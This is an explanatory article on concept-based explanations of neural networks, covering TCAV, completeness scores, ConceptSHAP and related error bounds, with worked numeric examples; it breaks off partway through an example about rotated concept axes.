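# Concept-Based Explanations of Neural Networks: Completeness, Causal Tests and the Choice of Concepts

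## What is a concept-based explanation?

A concept-based explanation accounts for a trained neural network's output in terms of properties that people recognise and can name, such as stripes on an animal or rude service in a restaurant review. It is one branch of explainable AI, the field that tries to make such networks' decisions understandable. Many methods in that field give each small piece of the input, such as a pixel or a word, a number for how much it mattered, while concept methods use properties instead. The usual starting point is TCAV, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). Researchers still use its techniques. For example, *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) applies them to software that grades language learners' speech.

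An image classifier is a network that turns the pixels of a photograph into one score per class. If it gives a photograph a high score for "zebra", a saliency map can explain that score at the level of pixels. To make the map, a program computes how much the zebra score would change if each pixel changed a little, and draws the pixels with larger effects brighter. If the map is bright over the animal's flank, the reason for the score could be the stripes, the colours or the curve of the belly. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) criticise saliency maps in general for showing where in the image the network was sensitive but not what it was sensitive to. A map also covers only one photograph, so anyone who wants a conclusion about zebras in general has to look through many maps and judge by eye.

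The statement "stripes raised the zebra score" names a property and can hold for the whole zebra class. It is a claim about the network, not about zebras, which have stripes whether or not the classifier uses them.

### Activations and concept directions

A neural network works in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Choose a layer and cut the network there. The part before the cut, φ, turns an input x into that layer's activations, the list of numbers φ(x). The part after the cut, h, turns the activations into the output. The whole network is then

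f = h∘φ, that is, f(x) = h(φ(x)),

and hₖ stands for the score of a single class k, such as zebra.

A layer's activations place each photograph at a point in a space, just as two coordinates place a point on a sheet of paper. The space has one dimension for each activation, and real layers have many. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a late layer in the image network VGG-16, which has 7 × 7 × 512 activations, about 25,000. A single activation seldom means anything to a person, but photographs that share a property often lie towards one side of the space, so a direction can represent a concept. Moving a point in the "striped" direction makes its activations more like those of striped photographs. A photograph's concept score measures how far it already lies in that direction, and is the dot product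 φ(x) · v of its activations φ(x) with the direction v.

The choice of layer affects how accurately some concepts can be detected. Kim and colleagues could pick out colours accurately at every layer of the networks they tested, but they could pick out people and objects more accurately at later layers.

### TCAV step by step

To use Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the user gathers a set of photographs that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random photographs. The concept photographs need not come from the network's training data; for one test, Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. φ maps both sets to activations, and a linear classifier finds a flat boundary that separates the activations of the striped photographs from those of the random ones. The concept activation vector v is the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary,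 pointing to the striped side.

Then come the zebras. For each zebra photograph x, the user computes how fast the zebra score changes as the activations move a tiny step ε along v:

Sₖ(x) = lim (ε→0) [hₖ(φ(x) + εv) − hₖ(φ(x))] / ε = ∇hₖ(φ(x)) · v

This is a directional derivative. The gradient ∇hₖ lists the rates at which the score changes with each activation, and the dot product keeps the part of that change which lies along the concept. A positive Sₖ(x) means that slightly more "stripedness" would raise the zebra score of that photograph. The TCAV score is the share of the class for which this holds:

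TCAV = |{x ∈ Xₖ : Sₖ(x) > 0}| / |Xₖ|

Here Xₖ is the set of inputs of class k, and |Xₖ| is the number of inputs in that set. A score near 1 means the concept raises the network's "zebra" output for almost every input in the class, a score near 0 means it lowers that output for almost every input, and 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

An invented example makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose the layer has two activations, striped photographs scatter evenly in all directions around the point (5, 4), and random photographs scatter just as widely around (1, 1). The best boundary crosses the line between the two centres at right angles, so v points along (4, 3), which at length 1 is (0.8, 0.6). Let the rest of the network compute the zebra score as hₖ = 6a₁ − a₁² + 3a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the two activations. Its gradient is (6 − 2a₁, 3). Four zebra photographs then give these values:

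| Photograph | Activations φ(x) | Gradient of hₖ | Sₖ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | (4, 3) | 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5.0 |
| B | (2, 1) | (2, 3) | 2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 3.4 |
| C | (4, 2) | (−2, 3) | −2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 0.2 |
| D | (5, 3) | (−4, 3) | −4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = −1.4 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Photograph C, at 0.2, counts as much as photograph A, at 5.0. Suppose the user draws a different batch of random photographs, centred on (1, 1.5). The vector turns slightly, to about (0.85, 0.53), and C drops from 0.2 to −0.1. The score is now 0.5, "no consistent effect", although the network has not changed.

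The last step is to check whether the scores could be due to chance. Any two sets of photographs, even random ones, will give a boundary and so a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fit many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random photographs, and run a t-test on whether the resulting scores differ from 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues describe the check as a comparison between the concept's scores and those of random vectors. The test rejected a high score that "dotted" got for zebras at one layer, and "striped" always ranked first among the vectors that passed.

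### How far to believe a TCAV score

In two widely used image networks, Kim and colleagues found that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras, as expected. They also found that a "female" concept was highly relevant to the class "apron", although gender was not among the networks' labels. Another network they tested graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4 and often mistook level 1 for level 2. TCAV gave a high score at level 1 to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with more severe disease. A doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight at level 1.

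The same researchers also built a test case with a known answer, because plausible findings do not prove that a network works as described. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote a caption on each, and trained four networks on versions of the data in which different shares of the captions were wrong. Then they removed the captions. A network that stayed accurate must have relied on the picture. All four networks did so for cabs, but the results for cucumbers varied by network. The TCAV scores matched this pattern in both classes. This is good evidence, but the test was small, and a caption is much easier to separate from the rest of a photograph than most concepts are.

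Jumps like the one from 0.75 to 0.5 in the example above can happen in practice. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that a user may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They proved that the variance of the vector shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number N of random photographs grows, and experiments on images, tables, text and image-text models agreed. The variance of the TCAV score often does not shrink with it, because photographs like C, with a derivative close to zero, keep switching between yes and no even when the vector is estimated precisely. Wenkmann and Garreau advise splitting the random photographs over several runs and averaging the scores. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, instead propose using all the random photographs for a single vector and replacing the yes-or-no vote with a graded one, in which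 a derivative near zero counts as about a half. Under their statistical model, a version tuned to give the same average score as the several-run method has roughly a third less variance. Their approach looks like the better fix, since it removes the hard cutoff at zero that causes the problem.

Neither repair helps if the vector is mislabelled. The user calls it "striped" because the example photographs show stripes, but if many of them are also red, the vector may represent both stripes and redness. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement. They also showed that a vector can depend on where in the image the concept appears, so that it means "stripes on the right", and that vectors for the same concept at two layers can have different effects on the output. In a skin-cancer classifier, they found concepts so entangled that the TCAV results had no clear interpretation. The t-test does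 little to detect entanglement, because an entangled vector can still give consistent scores.

### Other kinds of concept method

TCAV needs a person to supply the concepts, and it explains a network that already exists. Other methods differ on one or both points, and Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) sort the field by these two choices in *Interpreto*, their software library for explaining language models. The main kinds are these:

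- Concepts named by people. Someone provides labelled examples of each concept, as in TCAV, and the method tests only what that person thought of.
- Clustering. An algorithm groups pieces of input whose activations lie close together and treats each group as a concept. ACE, short for Automated Concept-based Explanation, works this way.
- Matrix factorisation. An algorithm stacks the activations of many inputs into a table and rebuilds it, approximately, from a small set of directions and the amount of each direction in each input.
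- Sparse autoencoders. A second network learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of directions, with only a few of them active for any one input.
- Concept bottleneck models. These are networks built to predict named concepts first and then to compute the output from those predictions. The four kinds above usually serve to explain a finished network.

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduces ACE, which cuts about 50 images of one class into segments at three sizes to catch textures, parts and whole objects. It runs each segment through the network, clusters the activations, drops the outliers and ranks the clusters by TCAV score. For police vans, the tyres and the police logo ranked near the top. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball, and the researchers found a jersey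 in 48 of the 50 training images they checked. A person listing basketball concepts could easily have left jerseys out. People still have to name the clusters, and they only partly agree on the names. When 30 participants described clusters in one word, a little over half on average chose the most common word or a synonym of it.

In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) write clustering, factorisation and sparse autoencoders as one problem, A ≈ UVᵀ. The table A has one row of activations per input, V holds the concept directions, and U holds the amount of each concept in each input. The methods differ in how they restrict U and V. Clustering allows one concept per input, so a rabbit on grass has to count as either rabbit or grass. Non-negative factorisation forbids negative amounts, so concepts can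 only add up, like parts of a whole. Principal component analysis requires the directions to be at right angles. It rebuilt the activations best in their tests, with a relative error of 0.54 on the image network ResNet50, against 0.57 for non-negative factorisation and 0.66 for clustering. But its concepts changed the most when the researchers extracted them again from another part of the data.

*Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems* points out that the idea of one direction per concept weakens as models grow, because large models tend to pack many factors into overlapping directions. Sparse autoencoders suit large models because their bigger dictionary of directions leaves room to separate those factors. In the version described in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an encoder turns the activations a = φ(x) into a long list z = σ(Wa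 + b), where σ is a simple non-linear function, and a decoder rebuilds them as â = W′z + b′. The columns of W′ are the directions. Training rewards keeping â close to a and most entries of z at zero. According to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), z can be more than 100 times as long as the list of activations. That is too many entries to name by hand, so researchers usually collect the inputs that activate an entry and have a language model guess what they share.

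A concept bottleneck model avoids the search because φ(x), in the notation above, is itself the list of concept scores, and h takes no other input. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained one to predict ten clinical findings from knee x-rays, including bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and to grade arthritis from those findings. A radiologist who thinks the model has scored a smudge as a bone spur can correct that score and get a new grade. In the original design, someone has to label every concept in the training data before training.

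### Three ways to fail

An explanation from any of these methods can leave out something the output depends on. TCAV scores each concept separately, so its scores don't show whether more concepts are needed. Yeh and colleagues warn that ten concepts may all score highly and still be far from enough to understand the predictions. They propose a completeness score that measures how much of the network's accuracy the concept scores alone can recover.

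A concept-based explanation can also name a concept the model does not use. Schnoor and colleagues distinguish whether a network encodes a concept, which the accuracy of the linear classifier measures, from whether the concept affects the prediction. For example, a zebra classifier might encode accurate information about grass that has no effect on the zebra score. The directional derivative is meant to detect such cases, but it measures the effect of a tiny step along a vector that may be mislabeled. A more demanding test, and the idea behind a causal concept effect, is to change the stripes themselves and observe the output.

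An explanation may also be one that people can't use. A doctor would not know what to do with a list of 100,000 directions, even if the list were complete and every direction mattered to the output. Explanations that look clear can also fail to inform people. In a 50-person study by Kim and colleagues, saliency maps conveyed which of two concepts mattered more only 52% of the time.

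## How is it measured whether a set of concepts is complete?

TCAV scores each concept separately, so ten concepts can all score high and still leave much of a classifier's output unexplained. They may overlap heavily, or they may all matter little to the prediction. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a case in which several concepts are mildly related to the prediction, but nobody has found the one it mainly depends on.

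The completeness score that Yeh and colleagues proposed tests all ten concepts together. A program discards everything about each photograph except its concept scores, then measures how accurately the rest of the network can classify the photographs from those scores. If accuracy hardly drops, the scores contain nearly all the information needed for the classification. The idea comes from statistics, where a summary of data is "sufficient" for a purpose if the full data would add nothing to it. Yeh and colleagues assume that the scores of a complete set of concepts are sufficient in this sense for the network's output.

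### From concept scores back to an output

Many image networks process a photograph in overlapping parts. For example, a late layer of VGG-16 has a 7 × 7 grid of positions, each with 512 activations and each covering a square of 164 × 164 pixels in a 224 × 224 photograph. Yeh and colleagues score each part separately, so the scores also show where in the photograph a concept appears.

Let v₁, …, vₘ be the m concept directions, each of length 1. For each part, the program scales the activations to length 1, takes their dot product with each direction and sets any product below a threshold β to zero. The exact value of a low product doesn't matter, because it means only that the part does not resemble the concept. The program then scales the part's remaining scores to length 1. With three concepts and β = 0.2, for example, products of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4 become 0.7, 0 and 0.4, and then 0.87, 0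 and 0.50. The list s(x) contains the scores of all the parts. For ten concepts in VGG-16, it has 490 numbers, compared with about 25,000 activations.

The rest of the network, h, can't take the concept scores s(x) as input because its input must be a full list of activations. So the program trains a map g that turns the scores back into a list of the right length. In the experiments, g was a two-layer network with 500 hidden units. Training changes only g and leaves the parameters of h fixed.

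Yeh and colleagues keep h and train only g, both so that the score depends on the model they want to explain and because this takes much less computing. Training a new classifier to predict the labels directly from the concept scores would be simpler, but that classifier might succeed in a way unrelated to the explained model.

The completeness score η then compares two accuracies:

η(v₁, …, vₘ) = [max_g P(y = argmaxₖ hₖ(g(s(x)))) − r] / [P(y = argmaxₖ hₖ(φ(x))) − r]

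Here y is the correct label, and argmaxₖ picks the class with the highest score. The probability in the numerator is the network's accuracy when it uses only the concept scores, with the best possible g. The probability in the denominator is the ordinary accuracy of f. The formula subtracts r, the accuracy of random guessing, from both so that useless concepts score 0. A score of 1 means the network is as accurate with the concept scores as with the full activations. Both accuracies measure agreement with the correct labels, not with the network's own outputs, so the network can still make different mistakes in the two cases when the accuracies are equal.

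Take a classifier with 50 kinds of animal, where a random guess is right 2% of the time. If the full network is right for 90% of the photographs and the concept scores alone give 70%, then

η = (0.70 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.68 / 0.88 ≈ 0.77.

The correction for chance hardly changes the score here, since the plain ratio of 0.70 to 0.90 is 0.78, but it has a large effect when there are few classes. For a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, r is 0.5, and the same two accuracies give 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50.

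In their 2022 chapter, Yeh and colleagues recommend that a user who gets a low score label more concepts and measure again. A high score is harder to act on when the concepts make no sense to people. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the network may then be using concepts that are hard to explain.

### Why one missing concept can matter so much

Yeh and colleagues illustrate the score with XOR ("exclusive or"), a function that outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The inputs are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and each input is a concept. φ leaves the inputs unchanged.

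With three inputs, suppose the user has found the first two concepts but not the third. If the first two are 1 and 0, the output is 1 when the third is 0 and 0 when the third is 1, and each happens half the time. The other combinations of the first two leave the same uncertainty, so the best possible guess is right half the time. This is no better than chance, so the completeness score is 0. Once the user adds the third concept, the output can be predicted exactly and the score is 1. The same pattern holds for any number of inputs, so with twenty concepts, any nineteen of them give a score of 0.

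Yeh and colleagues write that TCAV "might not" retrieve the concepts in this example. For two inputs the calculation is short enough to do in full. A derivative needs a smooth function, and the simplest one that agrees with XOR at 0 and 1 is

h(a₁, a₂) = a₁ + a₂ − 2a₁a₂, with gradient (1 − 2a₂, 1 − 2a₁).

Two inputs belong to the class with output 1:

| Input (a₁, a₂) | Gradient | Derivative along concept 1 | Derivative along concept 2 |
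|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, −1) | +1 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1 | +1 |

Each concept has one positive derivative out of two, so each gets a TCAV score of 0.5. Under the t-test of Kim and colleagues, this counts as no consistent effect, so a user will drop both concepts, although together they completely determine the output. Changing either input always flips the output, but the effect is inconsistent because its direction depends on the other input. The graded votes that Schnoor and colleagues propose also average 0.5, because the derivatives +1 and −1 lie equally far from zero on opposite sides.

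A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the work of Yeh and colleagues, called the XOR example pathological, since a subset of concepts usually carries some information, and noted that the score reflects this. A milder example is a network that outputs the majority of three coin flips. Someone who knows one flip can guess the majority correctly 75% of the time, which gives a completeness score of (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Knowing a second flip leaves the accuracy at 75%, because the two flips determine the majority when they agree, but the third flip decides it when they differ. Knowing all three flips gives a score of 1. So adding a concept can leave the score unchanged even though the full explanation needs that concept.

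### Searching for a complete set

Yeh and colleagues also use completeness to find concepts, without anyone labelling examples. The program starts with m directions and adjusts them together with g, leaving φ and h fixed, to make this quantity as large as possible:

average of log h_y(g(s(x))) + λ₁ · closeness − λ₂ · overlap

The objective includes the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label when given only the concept scores. This term replaces accuracy, which changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient. Alone, it would reward any directions that help recover the label, even ones a person couldn't interpret. The closeness and overlap terms are meant to make the directions easier to interpret, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their weights.

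Closeness is the average dot product between each direction and the K training parts that lie nearest to it:

closeness = (1 / mK) · Σₖ Σₚ φ(p) · vₖ, where p runs over the K parts nearest to vₖ.

Raising it pulls a direction towards a tight group of similar parts, such as patches of grass. People learn what the concept is by looking at those parts, so the parts ought to resemble one another. K is roughly half the average number of examples in a class. Overlap is the average dot product between different directions:

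overlap = (1 / m(m − 1)) · Σ vⱼ · vₖ, over all j ≠ k.

Lowering it pushes the directions apart, so that the program does not spend five directions on the same patch of grass.

This differs from principal component analysis (PCA), which aims to rebuild the activations as accurately as possible by keeping the directions along which they vary most. In an appendix, Yeh and colleagues prove that PCA's directions are the best choice for a squared-error version of completeness, but only under strict conditions. The main condition is that h preserves distances, so that a small error in the activations stays small in the output. Real networks often violate this condition because later layers can magnify a small error enough to change the output. A set of directions can therefore rebuild the activations well and still lose information the classification needs.

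The user chooses the layer, the number of concepts, the threshold β, the form of g and the two weights. To choose the layer, Yeh and colleagues start with the one closest to the output and work backwards until reaching one the user "is happy with". A reviewer found this method too subjective. On their simplest dataset, they varied β and the two weights one at a time over a fairly wide range, and completeness stayed above 0.93.

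### ConceptSHAP: dividing the credit

Once a set of concepts has a high completeness score, a user will want to know which of them matter most. Scoring each concept alone does not answer this, since in the XOR example every concept would score zero. Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Their version, ConceptSHAP, divides the completeness score among the concepts.

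Imagine adding the concepts one at a time and writing down how much each raises the score when it joins. The result depends on the order, so ConceptSHAP takes the average over every possible order. As a formula, the share of concept i is

shareᵢ = Σ over G of [|G|! (m − |G| − 1)! / m!] · [η(G ∪ {i}) − η(G)],

where G runs over every group of concepts that leaves out i, including the empty group. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of G come before i.

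Say that "striped" has a completeness score of 0.5 alone, "hoofed" has 0.3 alone, and the two have 0.9 together. With two concepts there are only two orders:

| Order | Added by "striped" | Added by "hoofed" |
|---|---|---|
| "Striped" first | 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| "Hoofed" first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The shares add up to 0.9. Both concepts get more than they scored alone, because each is more useful when the other is present. For two-input XOR, the concept added first contributes 0 and the one added second contributes 1, so each gets a share of 0.5. These shares describe the network better than two TCAV scores that mean "no consistent effect".

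The averaging may look arbitrary, but it is the only rule that meets these four conditions:

- Efficiency. The shares add up to the completeness score of the whole set.
- Symmetry. Two concepts that would add the same amount to any group get the same share.
- Dummy. A concept that adds nothing to any group gets a share of zero.
- Additivity. If a user combines two completeness scores in a weighted sum, each concept's share is the same weighted sum of its two separate shares.

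Additivity lets Yeh and colleagues split the shares by class. For example, they can compute completeness for rabbits only and get each concept's share for that class. The class shares, weighted by class size, add up to the overall share. Symmetry gives identical concepts equal shares, which can mislead users. If a set contains two copies of a concept with a completeness score of 0.6, each copy gets 0.3, and a user who looks at only one copy will think the concept is half as important as it is.

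The number of possible groups of concepts doubles with each new concept. For 53 concepts there are about nine quadrillion groups, too many to score. Yeh and colleagues therefore estimate each concept's share by regression, using a method called KernelSHAP.

*CBM-Bench* (2026), a test suite for concept bottleneck models, uses insertion and deletion curves, which track how a prediction changes as concepts are added or removed. The curves test whether the concepts together contain the evidence behind a prediction, and whether a few of them contain most of it. ConceptSHAP divides the accuracy measured over a whole dataset among the concepts. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) instead divide a single prediction among the concepts and work out when the parts sum to it exactly.

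### Tests on shapes, animals and film reviews

Yeh and colleagues tried their method on a five-layer network, a four-layer network and a larger one, Inception-V3, an image classifier from the mid-2010s. All three are small by current standards, so good results on them are weak evidence of how well the method would work on a large language model.

The five-layer network classified artificial images for which the researchers knew the right concepts in advance. Each of 15 shapes, such as a cross, appeared in an image with probability one half, in a random colour and position. The network had to answer 15 yes-or-no questions about each image, and the correct answers depended on only five of the shapes. Some questions were simple, such as whether one particular shape was present, while five involved XOR. The network's accuracy was 0.999, so it must have detected all five relevant shapes.

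The researchers then used each of several methods to find five concepts. For every concept, participants looked at the ten image parts nearest to its direction and picked the shape they had in common. The 20 participants were graduate students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each judged two methods, so eight people judged each method. The researchers also measured automatically how accurately each relevant shape could be detected using the direction that matched it best.

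| Method | Relevant shapes found, of 5 | Answers matching the most common one, of 5 | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness-based search | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.98 |
| PCA | 3.88 | 4.38 | 0.88 |
| k-means clustering | 3.75 | 4.75 | 0.86 |
| ACE, with square patches | 3.00 | 4.63 | 0.74 |
| ACE, with image segments | 2.75 | 4.75 | not tested |

All eight people who judged the completeness-based search found all five shapes that mattered. People who saw ACE's concepts nearly always agreed on what those concepts were but found only about three of the five shapes, so a concept can be clear to people even if the network does not need it. Yeh and colleagues list how the other methods failed: ACE found the same shape more than once, one of PCA's directions showed two shapes together in all ten image parts, and k-means picked out a shape that had no bearing on the answers.

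However, the test suits the method, because each concept was a compact object that fitted into a part of the image, which is the kind of concept the closeness term favours. The NeurIPS reviewer who objected to the XOR example also suspected that a search would struggle with such functions, because nothing improves until the last concept is in place. The test did not settle this, because each relevant shape also appeared in questions without XOR, which could guide the search towards it.

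For a more realistic test, Yeh and colleagues used Animals with Attributes, photographs of 50 kinds of animal on which Inception-V3 had an accuracy of 0.9. They searched for 70 concepts, but some were nearly identical despite the penalty on overlap. They removed one concept from each pair whose dot product was above 0.95, which left 53. Finding the concepts and computing their shares took about three hours on one graphics card.

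ACE looks for concepts one class at a time, but this search covers all classes at once, so different animals can share a concept. A grass texture was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, and an oval head with large round black eyes was important for rabbits, squirrels and weasels. Grass is part of a photograph's setting, and a user might well want to know that the setting helps to recover the label.

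The search reached higher completeness than every other method in the comparison, and much higher than the same search without the completeness part of its objective. This shows that the objective works as intended, but the comparison with the other methods is weak because none of them tries to maximise completeness.

In a second study, ten people saw four image parts from one concept and chose which of three other parts belonged with them. They were right 73% of the time for concepts from the completeness-based search, 60% for k-means and 27% for PCA, where guessing would give 33%. Each method was tested on three concepts, so each percentage rests on 30 answers, and the completeness-based search beat k-means by four answers. PCA's directions look uninterpretable, but the study is too small to show that people find the completeness-based concepts clearer than those from k-means.

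The four-layer network classified film reviews as positive or negative, also with an accuracy of 0.9. Here a part was a run of ten words, and the search was limited to four concepts, which had a completeness score of 0.97. With chance at 0.5, this means the concept scores alone gave an accuracy of about 0.89, only slightly below that of the full network.

To check that the concepts affected the output, the researchers added five phrases typical of one concept to the end of every test review. The average prediction before the change was 0.516, where higher means more positive.

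| Concept | Frequent words in its phrases | ConceptSHAP share | Average prediction with phrases added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste, poorly | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | not, too, even, never | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | like, love, good, character | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent, perfectly, wonderful, hilarious | 0.141 | 0.678 |

A reviewer had pointed out that any added text might disturb the network, so the published version includes a control in which adding five random sentences moved the average only to 0.498. The phrases for all four concepts had larger effects, each in the expected direction. The shares in the table add up to 0.90, although efficiency requires a total of 0.97, and Yeh and colleagues do not explain the difference.

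Adding phrases from concept 1 lowered the average by 0.41 and adding phrases from concept 2 lowered it by only 0.15, yet concept 2 has the larger ConceptSHAP share. Yeh and colleagues suspect that concept 2 detects mildly negative reviews, which concept 1 misses. If so, a concept's share and the effect of changing the text are different quantities, and the shares are not a reliable guide to how the output would change if a review were ruder. Adding phrases is also a crude way to test this, because it introduces particular words along with the concept, and a network that had learned only a list of bad words would also react to "awful".

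## What does a high completeness score prove?

The completeness score of 0.97 for the four film-review concepts does not establish that the network uses those concepts or that they mean anything to people. Good recovery does, however, have some provable consequences.

### From good reconstruction to complete concepts

Kůr and colleagues describe a concept method as a pair of maps. An encoder E turns activations into concept scores, s(x) = E(φ(x)), and a decoder D turns the scores back into activations, as the map g does in the completeness score. They then define three errors. Each is a root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared size of the error over all inputs.

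- Reconstruction error, R, is the distance between the real activations φ(x) and the rebuilt ones D(s(x)).
- Fidelity error, F, is the distance between the real output f(x) and the output h(D(s(x))) that the network computes from the rebuilt activations.
- Completeness error, C, is the distance that remains between f(x) and q(s(x)) when q is the best possible function of the concept scores. This function can have any form and need not involve h.

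They always stand in this order:

C ≤ F ≤ L × R

The first inequality holds because q is the best function in a set that includes h∘D, so it can't do worse than h∘D. For the second, let L be the largest factor by which h can amplify a change, so that ‖h(a) − h(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖ for any two lists of activations a and b. If a is the real activations and b the rebuilt ones, the error in the output is at most L times the error in the activations. This holds for every input, so it also holds on average.

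With L = 2 and a reconstruction error of 0.1, the fidelity and completeness errors are each at most 0.2. These limits apply to the average, so the error on a single photograph can be much larger. If the rebuilt output were off by 2 for one photograph in a hundred and exact for the rest, the root mean square error would still be 0.2.

The chain is useful because principal component analysis, matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders are all designed to make R small, which lowers an upper bound on C. It also requires weaker assumptions about the network than the proof about principal components by Yeh and colleagues, which needed h to preserve distances. But a small C does not imply a small R. If h ignores the part of the activations that encodes grass, an encoder can discard that part, which makes R large but leaves C unchanged. TCAV has no decoder, so the guarantee does not cover it.

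### Contributions that add up to the output

"Complete" can also describe attributions, the numbers that give each concept's contribution to one output. Attributions are complete if their sum plus a fixed baseline equals that output, which a complete set of concepts does not guarantee.

Three rules for computing contributions are common. Insertion starts with every concept score at zero and measures how much the output changes when one score is set to its real value. Occlusion starts with the real scores and measures how much the output drops when one is set to zero. Gradient times input multiplies a concept's score by the rate at which the output changes with that score.

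If a linear head computes the zebra score as 1 + 3s₁ + 2s₂, a photograph that scores 2 for "striped" (s₁) and 1 for "hoofed" (s₂) gets a zebra score of 9. For comparison, the smooth version of XOR, s₁ + s₂ − 2s₁s₂, outputs 0 when both inputs are 1.

| Rule | Linear head, contributions | Baseline plus contributions (output 9) | XOR, contributions | Baseline plus contributions (output 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
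| Insertion | 6 and 2 | 9 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 6 and 2 | 9 | −1 and −1 | −2 |
| Gradient times input | 6 and 2 | 9 | −1 and −1 | −2 |

In the linear head, "striped" adds 3 × 2 = 6 whatever the value of "hoofed", so a rule gives the same contribution whether it adds the concept, removes it or multiplies its value by its slope. In XOR, the effect of each input depends on the other. The two inputs completely determine the output, but no rule gives contributions that add up to it.

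Kůr and colleagues prove the agreement for any number of concepts, provided that the decoder and h together are linear apart from a constant. The contributions then add up exactly to the rebuilt output h(D(s(x))), so their sum differs from the network's real output by exactly the fidelity error. Curved heads add a further error, whose upper bound grows with the curvature and with the size of the concept scores.

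### How tight the guarantees are in practice

A proven limit is of little use if it is far above the real error, so Kůr and colleagues checked theirs on ResNet-50, an image classifier, with 25,000 photographs in each of three runs. They used five methods to extract 5, 25 or 50 concepts from two late layers, fitting on half the photographs and measuring on the other half. Only linear steps follow these layers, so a formula gives L exactly.

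| Limit | Result |
|---|---|
| F ≤ L × R | Loose. F was about a quarter of the limit at the last layer before the output and about a tenth at the earlier layer. |
| C ≤ F | The best replacement for h∘D that they found reduced the error by about 9% at most. |
| Attribution error, linear decoder | Exact, apart from rounding. |
| Attribution error, nonlinear decoder | Very loose. The limit was roughly 250 to 700 times the real error. |

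The first limit is loose because L describes the worst case, an error pointing in the direction that h amplifies most, while the actual errors spread over many directions. At the earlier layer, errors in different parts of the photograph also partly cancelled when the network averaged over them. The second result can't show that C is close to F, since a function nobody tried might do better.

The exact result in the third row applies to the rebuilt score. With linear decoders, the contributions added up almost perfectly to the rebuilt score for the predicted class, but that score missed the network's real score by about 6. With the nonlinear decoder, extra concepts brought the rebuilt output closer to the real one but barely changed the insertion rule's error. The first limit would probably be even weaker deeper inside a network, because a safe value of L there comes from multiplying the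 worst cases of all the remaining layers.

There is also a simple way to make the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the real output. In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023) let a concept be a subspace spanned by several directions instead of a single direction. Their method treats whatever the concepts don't cover, the residual, as one more concept. At the last layer, the contributions of the concepts and the residual therefore always sum to the class score, apart from the constant.

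Suppose the class score is a₁ + a₂ and the only concept covers a₁. For a photograph with activations (4, −1), the concept contributes 4 and the residual contributes −1, which add up to the score of 3. If the user deletes the concept, the residual contributes all 3 and the sum is still exact. An exact sum therefore doesn't measure how much the named concepts explain. Vielhaben and colleagues measure that separately, by the share of the class's squared weights that lies within the concepts, which is 0.5 here. They also stopped adding concepts at a share of 0.5 when explaining a photograph of a police van. The concepts looked like windows, livery, blue lights, a building and tyres, and the residual covered mainly the background.

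An erasure test gives better evidence for their concepts. They erased concepts from photographs, starting with the most important, and filled the gaps with plausible surroundings. Accuracy fell faster than when they erased concepts found by k-means clustering or ACE.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general reason not to rely on sums. It proves that for moderately rich classes of model, a method whose attributions are complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. The theorem covers SHAP, the method behind ConceptSHAP's estimates. The theorem concerns input features such as pixels, and it doesn't apply to a purely linear head, which is simple enough that the contributions reveal the weights. But the layers between concepts taken from an early layer and the output are seldom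 linear.

### Any recoding of the activations is complete

Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ for stripes and a₂ for grass, and the zebra score is 2a₁, so the network ignores grass. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees and call the new coordinates concepts:

u₁ = (a₁ + a₂) / √2 and u₂ = (a₂ − a₁) / √2

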